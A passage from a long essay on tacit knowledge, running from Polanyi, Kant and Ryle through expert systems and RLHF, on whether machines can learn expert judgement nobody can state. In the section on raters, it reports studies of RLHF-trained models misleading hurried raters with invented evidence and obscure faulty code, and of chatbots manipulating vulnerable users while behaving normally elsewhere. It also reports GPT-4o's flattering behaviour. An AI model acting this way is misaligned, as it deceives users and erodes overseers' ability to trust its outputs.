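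He also cited an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Other psychologists disputed the result, though Polanyi reports that its main critic had accepted it by 1960. The experimenters had written down the rule before they started, even though the people they tested could not state it.

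The same is true of Polanyi's most famous example, riding a bicycle. Cyclists rarely know how they keep their balance, but Polanyi gave the rule. A rider who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tip. At five metres per second and five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about seven. The rule is short, but it doesn't help a child who is learning to ride.

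Polanyi concluded that people can use explicit knowledge only if they also have tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to learn by driving what its instructions mean in practice. Polanyi had made the same point about crafts in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where he called the rules of an art "maxims" that can guide practical knowledge but never replace it (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). This explains why a rulebook cannot make anyone an expert, but it does not show that the rulebook is incomplete.

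### A rule for applying the rule

Immanuel Kant made a more general argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule, and argued that any rule for applying a rule would itself take judgement to apply. For example, a doctor may know that she should not give trimethoprim to anyone who takes methotrexate, but she still has to decide whether that includes a patient who has missed the last three doses. A second rule could count anyone who has had a dose within the past month, but then the doctor has to decide what to do about a patient who is unsure of the date.

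Kant thought that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from rules. A physician or a judge might know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because they lack natural talent or have had too little practice with examples. He thought examples sharpen judgement, but also that they seldom match a rule exactly and can lead people to use rules as mere formulas.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, considers a signpost. Nothing on the post settles whether to walk the way its finger points or the opposite way. A notice could explain this, but people could misread the notice too. Wittgenstein argues that a signpost is still adequate if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, where people have been trained to follow the finger. An explanation needs to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise arise, not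 every one that somebody can imagine. People use the word "chair" without trouble, for example, even though they have no rule for whether it applies to something that keeps vanishing and reappearing.

Wittgenstein added that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes does not, and that this is an empirical matter. The same can be said of the doctor's rule. The regress is logically sound, but it makes no practical difference to this rule if doctors almost always agree about who takes methotrexate. If they often disagree, a clearer definition may help for a while.

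### Ryle's argument against consulting a rule first

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that an expert can act intelligently without first consulting rules, even silently and too fast to notice. He rejected what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable proposition and then carrying it out. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required another intelligent act of considering beforehand, and that act another, nobody could ever begin.

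Ryle pointed out that choosing a maxim and applying it both take good sense that no further proposition can supply. A man about to rescue a swimmer might know thousands of maxims, including recipes and rules of logic, and he has to think of the relevant one and ignore the rest. He then has to apply it with good sense, because a maxim is general and cannot fit every detail of the situation. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about instruction manuals. Readers must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one, so some skills have to work without instructions.

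In an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The poor player could memorise them all and still play badly. Ryle also used Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher adds another premise, and so on without end. More premises don't help because the pupil lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from them.

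Ryle's argument is about how people act intelligently, and he thought that skills could still be described. In the same lecture, he said that Izaak Walton drew principles from people who could already fish, Mrs Beeton from cooks, and Aristotle from people who could already reason. He believed that we can always say, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. But he called such principles "banisters for toddlers", because he thought they help only learners. That seems too strong. Experts can forget a step they know well, which is why pilots with decades of experience still use checklists. The doctor's card could help her for the same reason.

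### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what written instructions leave out. In the early 1970s, British laboratories were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that other researchers had already described in print. Collins found no laboratory that had made one work from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser.

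Some laser laboratories withheld details from competitors, but in other cases nobody realised there was anything to pass on. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and people who copied a working laser's layout made it short without knowing that its length mattered. Once physicists understood why the length mattered, they could explain it in a sentence.

Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge*, a post from the technology company's research blog, describes them:

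- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, for reasons such as secrecy, power or practical obstacles. An employee who knows not to ask for a pay rise when the boss seems unfriendly is unlikely to tell the boss so.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because drivers and cyclists treat one another differently from country to country.

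The experienced doctor probably has all three. Perhaps nobody has told the trainee that the hospital's letters usually arrive a month late, although anyone at the practice could have. Feeling for a swollen organ takes trained hands. Judging how far to press a patient about her medicines without offending her requires knowing local manners.

On this account, engineers can make some relational knowledge explicit and automate it, and physics can describe most bodily skills well enough for a robot to imitate them. Cisco treats only collective knowledge as a barrier to human-level AI, because machines do not take part in social life. But Collins gave driving in traffic as an example of collective knowledge, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. The taxis show that a machine can cope with a good deal of local custom without having grown up with it, though not that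 it could adapt to any country's roads, because operators choose and map the areas carefully and staff can help remotely.

### One rule and its exceptions

Researchers who tried to program common sense met the same difficulties in a practical form. One can see how by trying to write a complete rule for the invented patient:

1. *If a woman has a bladder infection, prescribe trimethoprim.* But some women are allergic to it.
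2. *Do so unless her record shows an allergy.* But one woman's record lists an allergy only because the tablets once made her feel sick, and another woman is in early pregnancy, when doctors avoid the drug.
3. *Do so unless she has a true allergy or is in early pregnancy.* But a third woman takes methotrexate.
4. *Do so unless she also takes methotrexate.* But the hospital's prescription never reached the practice's record.
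5. *Ask her whether she takes it.* But she says no, because she takes it once a week and knows it only as her Monday tablet.
6. *Ask about tablets she takes only on certain days.* But she is feverish and confused. Her daughter would know, but the patient has told the practice not to discuss her health with her daughter.

The early exceptions are medical and would be in a good textbook, but the later ones concern missing letters, nicknames for tablets and a family quarrel, which a specialist might never mention in an interview about antibiotics. Exceptions can also combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, so nobody can check the rule against them all.

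John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the *qualification problem*. In his example, a rowing boat can be used to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of further conditions. Alexander said much the same about misfits. In 1980, McCarthy proposed a way for programs to assume that nothing is abnormal unless they have information to the contrary. Programmers can then write a short rule and add exceptions as they discover them. But the same assumption would endanger the patient, because a program that finds no methotrexate in her record will proceed as if she took none.

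As with Alexander's buttons, a short list may be enough if a few exceptions account for most of the affected patients. Suppose the most common exception affects 4% of patients, the next 2%, the next 1%, and so on, halving each time, and no patient has more than one. Together they affect 8% of patients, and a rule that lists the first five misses only 0.25% of patients. If there are instead 1,000 exceptions that each affect 0.01% of patients, together they affect 10%, and a rule that lists five of them still misses 9.95%.

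McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the *frame problem*, in 1969. A program that reasons by logic needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements. Logicians later found compact ways to express them, so this narrow version of the problem is no longer a serious obstacle.

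Philosophers took up a wider version, asking how a machine could tell which consequences matter. In 1984, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. This robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. They design a third to ignore irrelevant effects, but it does nothing except list thousands of effects to ignore. Ryle had raised the same problem about the rescuer, who has to disregard the recipes without first considering each one.

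Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general criticism of AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers at the time tried to give programs knowledge as separate facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that a fact is relevant only in some context, so a program would need more rules to recognise the context, and others to recognise the wider context around that. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with bodies, needs and a shared way of life. He and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules while experts see directly what to do. If an interviewer asks an expert for rules, she may therefore give the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

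Dreyfus was right that common sense would be very hard to program with explicit rules, but he was poor at predicting which tasks machines could do. He had scorned chess programs before one called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, without needing to see the board as a grandmaster does. Dreyfus aimed his criticism mainly at rule-based programs, and he thought it applied less to networks that learn from examples.

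### What engineers got from experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built *expert systems*, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, mostly drawn from interviews with specialists. One of the best known, Stanford University's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from the program. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five Stanford faculty members. A few hundred rules reproduced much of the experts' judgement on this narrow task, although ten patients are too few to show that the program was better.

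In 1984, McCarthy used MYCIN to show what its rules left out. If a user told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, he wrote, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before the course ended. The advice met the program's criteria, but none of them covered keeping the patient alive during treatment, perhaps because no doctor would need such a rule.

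Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in the field, thought its bottleneck was getting knowledge out of experts. An expert would typically state a rule, see the program apply it to a case, and object that this case was different. The engineer would ask why and add an exception. Keeping the rules up to date was also hard work. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders, grew from under 1,000 rules in 1980 to several thousand within a few years, partly because the company kept releasing new products.

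Better interviews can draw out more of what experts know. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how. Researchers then went through particular cases with them in detail, instead of asking about their general method. This produced a list of signs, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had seemed unable to state their knowledge partly because people had asked them the wrong questions.

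The interviews only partly succeeded. A list of signs helps a new nurse know where to look, but it doesn't specify how pale a baby has to be to cause concern, or how many signs justify treatment. An interviewer also cannot easily tell whether the list is complete, because neither the nurse nor the interviewer knows what they have missed. Comparing the list's predictions with the nurses' on new cases would be a better test.

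### Is know-how just knowledge of facts?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's division between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. They regard knowing how as a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that she can ride in that way. She doesn't have to be able to describe it, as long as she grasps it practically, as "this way". She also doesn't have to consider the fact before she sets off, so Ryle's regress never starts. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* also questions whether there are two types of knowledge. The Specter of Reason blog post *Stanley and Williamson's "Knowing How", Revisited* (2010) disputes at length the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

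Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She replies that the rider has to grasp the fact in the right way and use it at the right moment, and that a theory that just assumes the rider does this doesn't explain her success. Tanney also thinks that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense, and that in ordinary speech they often mean the same thing. She gives the example of a puppy that knows how to sit on command and knows that it should, and nobody would say it has two kinds of knowledge.

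The dispute does not settle whether expert skill can be written down as rules. If Stanley and Williamson are right, expert skill consists of facts, but some of them have the form "this is how to do it", and only a demonstration can show what "this" is. Printing such a sentence on the doctor's card would not help a trainee. If Ryle is right, a skill is not knowledge of facts, but someone may still be able to describe it in a book, as Mrs Beeton did.

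### From "cannot say" to "no machine can"

Comparing some of these abilities makes it easier to see why none of the claims about expert judgement implies the next.

| Ability | Can the person explain it? | Has anyone written rules for it? | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting the electric shock | No | Yes, a list of syllables | Yes |
| Balancing on a bicycle | Usually not | Yes, equations of motion | Yes |
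| Recognising a face | No | Only crude ones | Yes |
| Knowing when to press a patient | Partly | No | Not established |

The shock and bicycle examples show that a finite rule can capture an ability that a person cannot explain. Someone else can find the rule by watching what people do or by studying the task. In the bail study, a model that imitated the weaker judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, although no judge had spelled out its rules.

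Face recognition shows that a machine can have an ability for which nobody has written adequate rules. Every computer program is a finite set of rules if a rule is any instruction a computer can carry out. In that sense, claiming that no finite set of rules captures an ability means claiming that no ordinary program can have it. The arguments of Kant, Polanyi and Ryle do not support such a broad claim, because they concern rules that a person has to understand and apply, like a guideline a doctor could read and follow. A machine can do without rules of that kind. For example, a program that recognises faces may contain millions of numbers, none of which is an instruction about a facial feature such as the nose.

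The regress applies to people as well as machines. People escape it because training eventually lets them act without consulting another rule. A computer also escapes it, since its circuits carry out its basic instructions without interpreting them. The regress shows that applying rules must eventually depend on something other than a rule, but it does not show that this must be a human mind.

Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, makes all three claims within a few pages. Drawing on Polanyi, he starts from the idea that people who perform a skilled activity cannot fully know its rules. He concludes that nobody can codify the activity, and calls it "non-mechanisable". He also says that AI models based on a purely rational and discursive conception of knowledge cannot come close to matching such skills. Even if that is true, models built in some other way might match them.

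Smith also makes an argument that does not depend on tacit knowledge. He says that no model can learn to predict complex systems such as organisms, families and conversations, because nobody can collect data that represent their future behaviour. But he counts producing and interpreting language among the few tasks AI has already mastered, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about conversations. He also says AI has had no success at reading medical scans, but doctors in the collapsed-lung experiment were no better than the models on average.

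Ryle would have objected instead that getting the right answer is not enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it intelligent. For Ryle, a person acts intelligently if she is ready to notice, correct and learn from her own mistakes. A patient who only wants the right antibiotic may not care whether the software meets this standard, but it matters to her when her record is wrong, because software that can't detect a possible error or check it with her will keep proposing the same drug.

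## Can a machine learn judgement that nobody can state?

A machine can learn from a doctor's past decisions even if she cannot explain how she made them. Psychologists tried this in the 1960s using only a weighted sum. It worked surprisingly well, but the results also showed what a machine tends to miss when it learns by imitation.

### A formula fitted to the clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the test results of 861 psychiatric patients, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that gave a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated every profile for how psychotic the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula using the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses to set the weights, so each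 formula could capture only how its psychologist rated patients, including any bad habits.

He then compared the formulas' and the psychologists' judgements with the true diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when he fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

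The formulas did better because they were consistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and those differences can only make the ratings less accurate. But a psychologist may also depart from the usual weighting for a good reason, and the formula drops those departures too. Goldberg put the gain and the loss in one equation:

formula's correlation − psychologist's correlation = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

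Rₛ measures how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how closely the best formula of this kind reproduces the true diagnoses. G measures how well the two formulas agree. C measures how closely the psychologist's departures from the first formula match the true diagnoses' departures from the second, so it is positive if the psychologist tends to make exceptions for the right patients.

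For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula therefore gained about 0.072 from consistency and lost about 0.046 by dropping good exceptions. If C had been about 0.13, the typical psychologist would have matched the formula. The psychologists saw only the 11 scores, so they could not spot a broken leg. People with useful private information could well do better than their formulas, as the best 10% of bail judges did.

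Averaging is another way to remove inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to that average. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the inconsistency, so the formula removed little more, and it also discarded some good judgements that departed from its rule. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every new patient, whereas a formula can rate new patients without them once it has been fitted.

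Imitating an expert does not correct a bad way of judging. The formula for the least accurate psychologist scored 0.16, and the most accurate formula scored 0.43. An employer with no record of outcomes would not know which expert to copy, and Goldberg found that an expert's agreement with the group did not reliably identify the best one. Dawes later included formulas that simulate a judge among the "improper" models that can beat clinical intuition.

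### Getting round Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor (2014) called the problem that people know more than they can tell "Polanyi's paradox". He used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping and repetitive factory work but not jobs that need common sense or flexibility. A programmer has to spell out every step of a task, and cannot do so if the people who perform it don't know the steps.

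The formulas for the 29 psychologists only partly avoided this problem, because somebody had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers. Nobody can supply such a list for recognising a cat in a photograph, but modern machine learning doesn't need one. A program starts with millions of adjustable numbers, uses them to predict whether a photograph shows a cat, compares the prediction with a person's label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough photographs, it can usually label new ones correctly. The people who label the training photographs never have to explain how they recognise a cat.

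Autor reported that some researchers expected machines that learn from examples to match people eventually. Others suspected that these machines would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions, which would be a more serious version of what happened to the formulas.

### Learning from comparisons

Unlike a photograph, a graceful movement or a helpful reply has no correct label. People may be unable to demonstrate the movement or write the reply themselves, or to score either consistently out of ten, but they can often tell which of two attempts is better.

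Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to define a good backflip in terms of the robot's joints, and no person can demonstrate one with a single leg and no arms. The method has five steps:

1. The robot moves about, aimlessly at first, and the software picks two clips of one or two seconds each.
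2. A person watches both and chooses the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second program, the *reward model*, gives each clip a score r. The software adjusts this program so that its scores predict the person's choices better.
4. The software adjusts the robot's controller so that its movements earn higher scores.
5. The new movements provide new pairs of clips, and the process repeats.

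The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance of preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores, as with chess ratings. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

To fit the scores, the software gives each prediction a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. The software adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. If people chose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best gap between the scores would be about 1.39, which predicts an 80% chance of choosing A.

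Nobody wrote down a rule for a good backflip, and the reward model takes the place of one. It calculates its score from the movement itself, so it can also score clips that nobody has watched.

The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. This limits the predicted chance of any choice to 95%, so one slip on an obvious pair has little effect on the scores. The researchers preferred comparisons to marks because they found people gave comparisons much more consistently. OpenAI later trained language models, including the one behind the first ChatGPT, in a similar way, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

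The backflip is a counterexample to the common claim that people must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* makes this claim, citing a review of 102 trials of job programmes. In that review, measured features such as length and mentoring explained only about 30% of the variation in results for training programmes. The skill of the people running the programmes may explain some of the rest, but so may measurement error and unrecorded features, as the commentary acknowledges. Even if skill explained all the remaining variation, that would show that tacit knowledge matters, but it wouldn't show that a machine can learn it only from words.

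### What the best support agents knew

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied what happens when a machine learns from skilled workers and passes on what it learned. A software company gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during text chats. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the company's best agents. The tool learned from what those agents typed to customers, not from a manual they had written. Other agents could use its suggestions, edit them or ignore them.

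The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average across more than 5,000 agents. The gain was roughly 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

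We would expect this pattern if the tool spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. Weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. Agents also still worked faster during outages of the tool, so they had apparently learned something from it. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own earlier work, and may have accepted some that were worse than what they would have written.

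The tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the common ones, and the rarest had too few examples for the tool to learn from. This supports the second group in Autor's account. However, the tool used an early language model, and newer ones contain far more knowledge before anyone trains them on a company's chats.

Customer support by chat was also an unusually good setting for this kind of learning. Most of what an agent knew about a customer's problem appeared in the conversation, so the tool had nearly all the same information. A tool trained on a doctor's prescriptions would have much less, because prescriptions don't record what the patient said.

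### Does the machine then know anything?

Some philosophers would call what such a system has learned tacit knowledge, though in a narrower sense than Polanyi's. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. He applied the term to rules that are not written anywhere in a system but still cause its behaviour. Davies set three conditions:

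- The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Inputs that concern the same fact must go through a common internal mechanism, instead of each having its own memorised answer.
- Those inputs must share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition because their internal pattern for a word changes with its context. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent similar phrases by similar patterns, and she thinks this is enough for the same mechanism to process those phrases.

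Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edit also changed answers to differently worded questions, which it should not have done if the model had stored each sentence about the tower separately. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text that placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

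The edits did not always carry over to related questions, and some changed unrelated answers. Later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores the fact. Budding therefore calls the evidence preliminary. It also concerns facts anyone can state, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, so the knowledge is tacit only in how the model holds it. The example shows that a machine can follow a rule nobody wrote into it, but not that a model has a doctor's judgement.

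The computer scientist Peter Denning rejects this approach. According to Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, he argues that computers can process only what someone has represented as data, and that tacit knowledge does not fit that form. One of his examples is Cyc, a project to write down all of common sense, which had about 25 million entries after four decades and still did not produce expert judgement. Another is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a student exactly how to play beautifully.

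Cyc is good evidence that common sense is hard to write down as statements, but it did not test whether a machine can learn from examples. The violinist may be unable to explain her playing, but she can record it, and the recording can be used as data. Denning's argument is much stronger where knowledge leaves no trace in any record. If a doctor changes her mind because of how a patient hesitates, a system that receives only the prescription has no data from which to learn that judgement.

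In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, another computer scientist, accepts that machines have learned tacit skills such as recognising faces, but objects to making them learn what people could simply tell them. His example is a system that researchers trained on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle has simple rules. He compares this approach to that of a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

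It would be foolish, for instance, to let prescribing software learn the danger of combining methotrexate with trimethoprim from past prescriptions when any pharmacist could state it. Kambhampati's complaint is somewhat weaker now that people can give a language model a rule in plain words, though they still have to check that the model follows it.

### What the examples leave out

A model that learns from past prescriptions would also fail on the 10,000 women with identical records, five of whom take methotrexate. Suppose the doctor heard about the methotrexate in those five cases and chose a different antibiotic, but did not note why. Nothing in the model's data distinguishes those five prescriptions from careless slips, so a method that ignores slips will ignore them too. More data would not help, because a million prescriptions would contain 500 unexplained exceptions. The model needs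 the reason in its input, perhaps from a transcript of the consultation.

Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgements worked well because each patient had one diagnosis and the psychologists' errors partly cancelled out. But people who compare written answers may disagree because they want different things. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, the people who compared answers agreed only about 73% of the time. If a reward model gives each answer a single score, that score doesn't show whether people disagreed because they were careless, because the answers were about equally good, or because two groups had opposite needs.

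Comparisons also record which option people prefer but not how much it matters. Suppose doctors who know their patients well choose between two antibiotics for 100 patients with identical records. For 90 patients, the first drug is slightly better because it means fewer tablets. For the other ten, it is dangerous for reasons not in the record. The doctors choose the first drug 90 times, so the fitted score gap is about 2.2 in its favour, and a system trained on that score would recommend it to everyone. If the harm to each of the ten is more than nine times as bad as the inconvenience to each of the 90, giving everyone the second drug would be better.

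Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed this problem, which they call *hidden context*, and proved that the standard method ranks outputs by roughly how often each would be preferred to the alternatives across all the circumstances missing from the data. Although such a ranking is reasonable for some elections, it is a poor guide to what suits an individual patient.

A machine may also learn a clue that works only in the conditions in which its examples were collected. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses well but had learned to look for a watermark on the horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test could not reveal the mistake. Kambhampati's column in Communications of the ACM mentions that surgeons' pen marks on the skin could mislead a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. An experienced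 dermatologist would know that ink is not a symptom, even if she could not say exactly what makes a mole look dangerous.

The system's own training can change the conditions too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the result in the video game Pong was sometimes a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on for ever. The early comparisons had covered only part of what makes good play, and the player became very good at that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system changes. An organisation that collects its experts' judgements once and then dispenses with the experts would take the same risk.

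### Raters who approve what looks right

A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is right. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how much this matters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's preferences. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long text, and others were short computer programs. The researchers compared participants' judgements of answers from before and after RLHF.

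The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programs. After training, the model more often supported a wrong answer with invented or selective evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read or that passed the simple tests people tried. These were ways to win approval from people in a hurry, though nobody had trained the model to deceive.

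In signal detection terms, training of this kind can make wrong suggestions seem better, which moves their bell curve closer to the curve for right ones. People's d′ then falls even though they are as careful and knowledgeable as before. Experience with an earlier version of a system may therefore make a doctor too confident that she can catch its errors.

The models in this study were small, and raters with more time or better tools would probably have caught more errors. But Williams and colleagues (2024) later found a related problem in chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

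OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it concluded that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they could not describe the problem precisely. The formal evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, so the company released the update.

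### Choosing what to research

Scientists often speak of "taste", a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. They find it hard to put into rules and pass it on mostly by working together. Taste is therefore a good test of how much tacit judgement a machine can learn, and several groups have tried to teach it to machines.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked a system which of two AI research ideas had worked better in experiments. The system consisted of a version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 such pairs, and a tool for finding earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while a group of human experts was right 48.9% of the time. Models without this training did no better than chance on the full set of ideas, so the system must have learned something from the examples.

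The experts also did no better than chance, which suggests that this task does not measure what researchers mean by taste. Someone may be good at choosing important questions but bad at guessing which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark. The goal was already set in each pair, and choosing the goal is a large part of taste.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closer to the question of importance. The researchers trained a model on about 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper had many more citations than the other. They then used the model's scores to train a second model to propose ideas. The same procedure produced the backflip, but here the scientific community was the rater.

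Citations are easy to count, but they measure attention. A paper may attract them because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, and an important paper may go unnoticed for years. A model that learned to predict citations perfectly would help predict what other scientists will find interesting, but it would probably undervalue unfashionable problems that turn out to be important, which is where good taste is most useful. Published papers also show only the problems that somebody chose and finished, so the model would learn little about the ones that good researchers wisely left alone.

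Judging ideas before anyone has tried them has the same weakness as approving answers in a hurry. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts in language processing rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from other experts. The team then recruited 43 researchers and assigned them AI or human ideas to carry out, which took each researcher more than 100 hours. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the scores of the AI's ideas had fallen much more than those of the human ideas, and the AI's advantage had disappeared. A newer AI system might do better, but the result shows why an attractive proposal is poor evidence of taste, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

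Some developers have left the choice of goal to people. When Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025, a scientist had to give it a research goal. The system then generated hypotheses and ranked them through pairwise contests, with a rating like the one used in chess. Google described it as a tool for collaboration that was not meant to automate the scientific process. This division of work does not show that a machine could not choose goals. To choose well for a particular laboratory, however, a system would need information about what the staff are good at, what equipment they can borrow and which questions they care about enough to spend five years on. Published papers contain very little of this.

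## How far can an automatic check stand in for fit?

A machine would not have to learn a doctor's judgement if a simple test could pick out the prescriptions that fit. AI developers already rely heavily on automatic tests to train and evaluate their systems. A *checkable criterion* is a test that a machine can run on an output without a person, from checking the steps of a proof to asking another language model for its opinion. Few kinds of work allow the strictest checks, and checks that can be used on almost any work guarantee very little.

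### From proof to opinion

A *formal proof* spells out an argument so precisely that a program, such as Lean, can check every step. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from its model Astra on long-standing open problems, with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word a Lean user writes in place of a missing step. Such a check is valuable because few people can referee research-level proofs. In February, OpenAI had said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish without expert review whether its model's attempts at ten research problems were correct.

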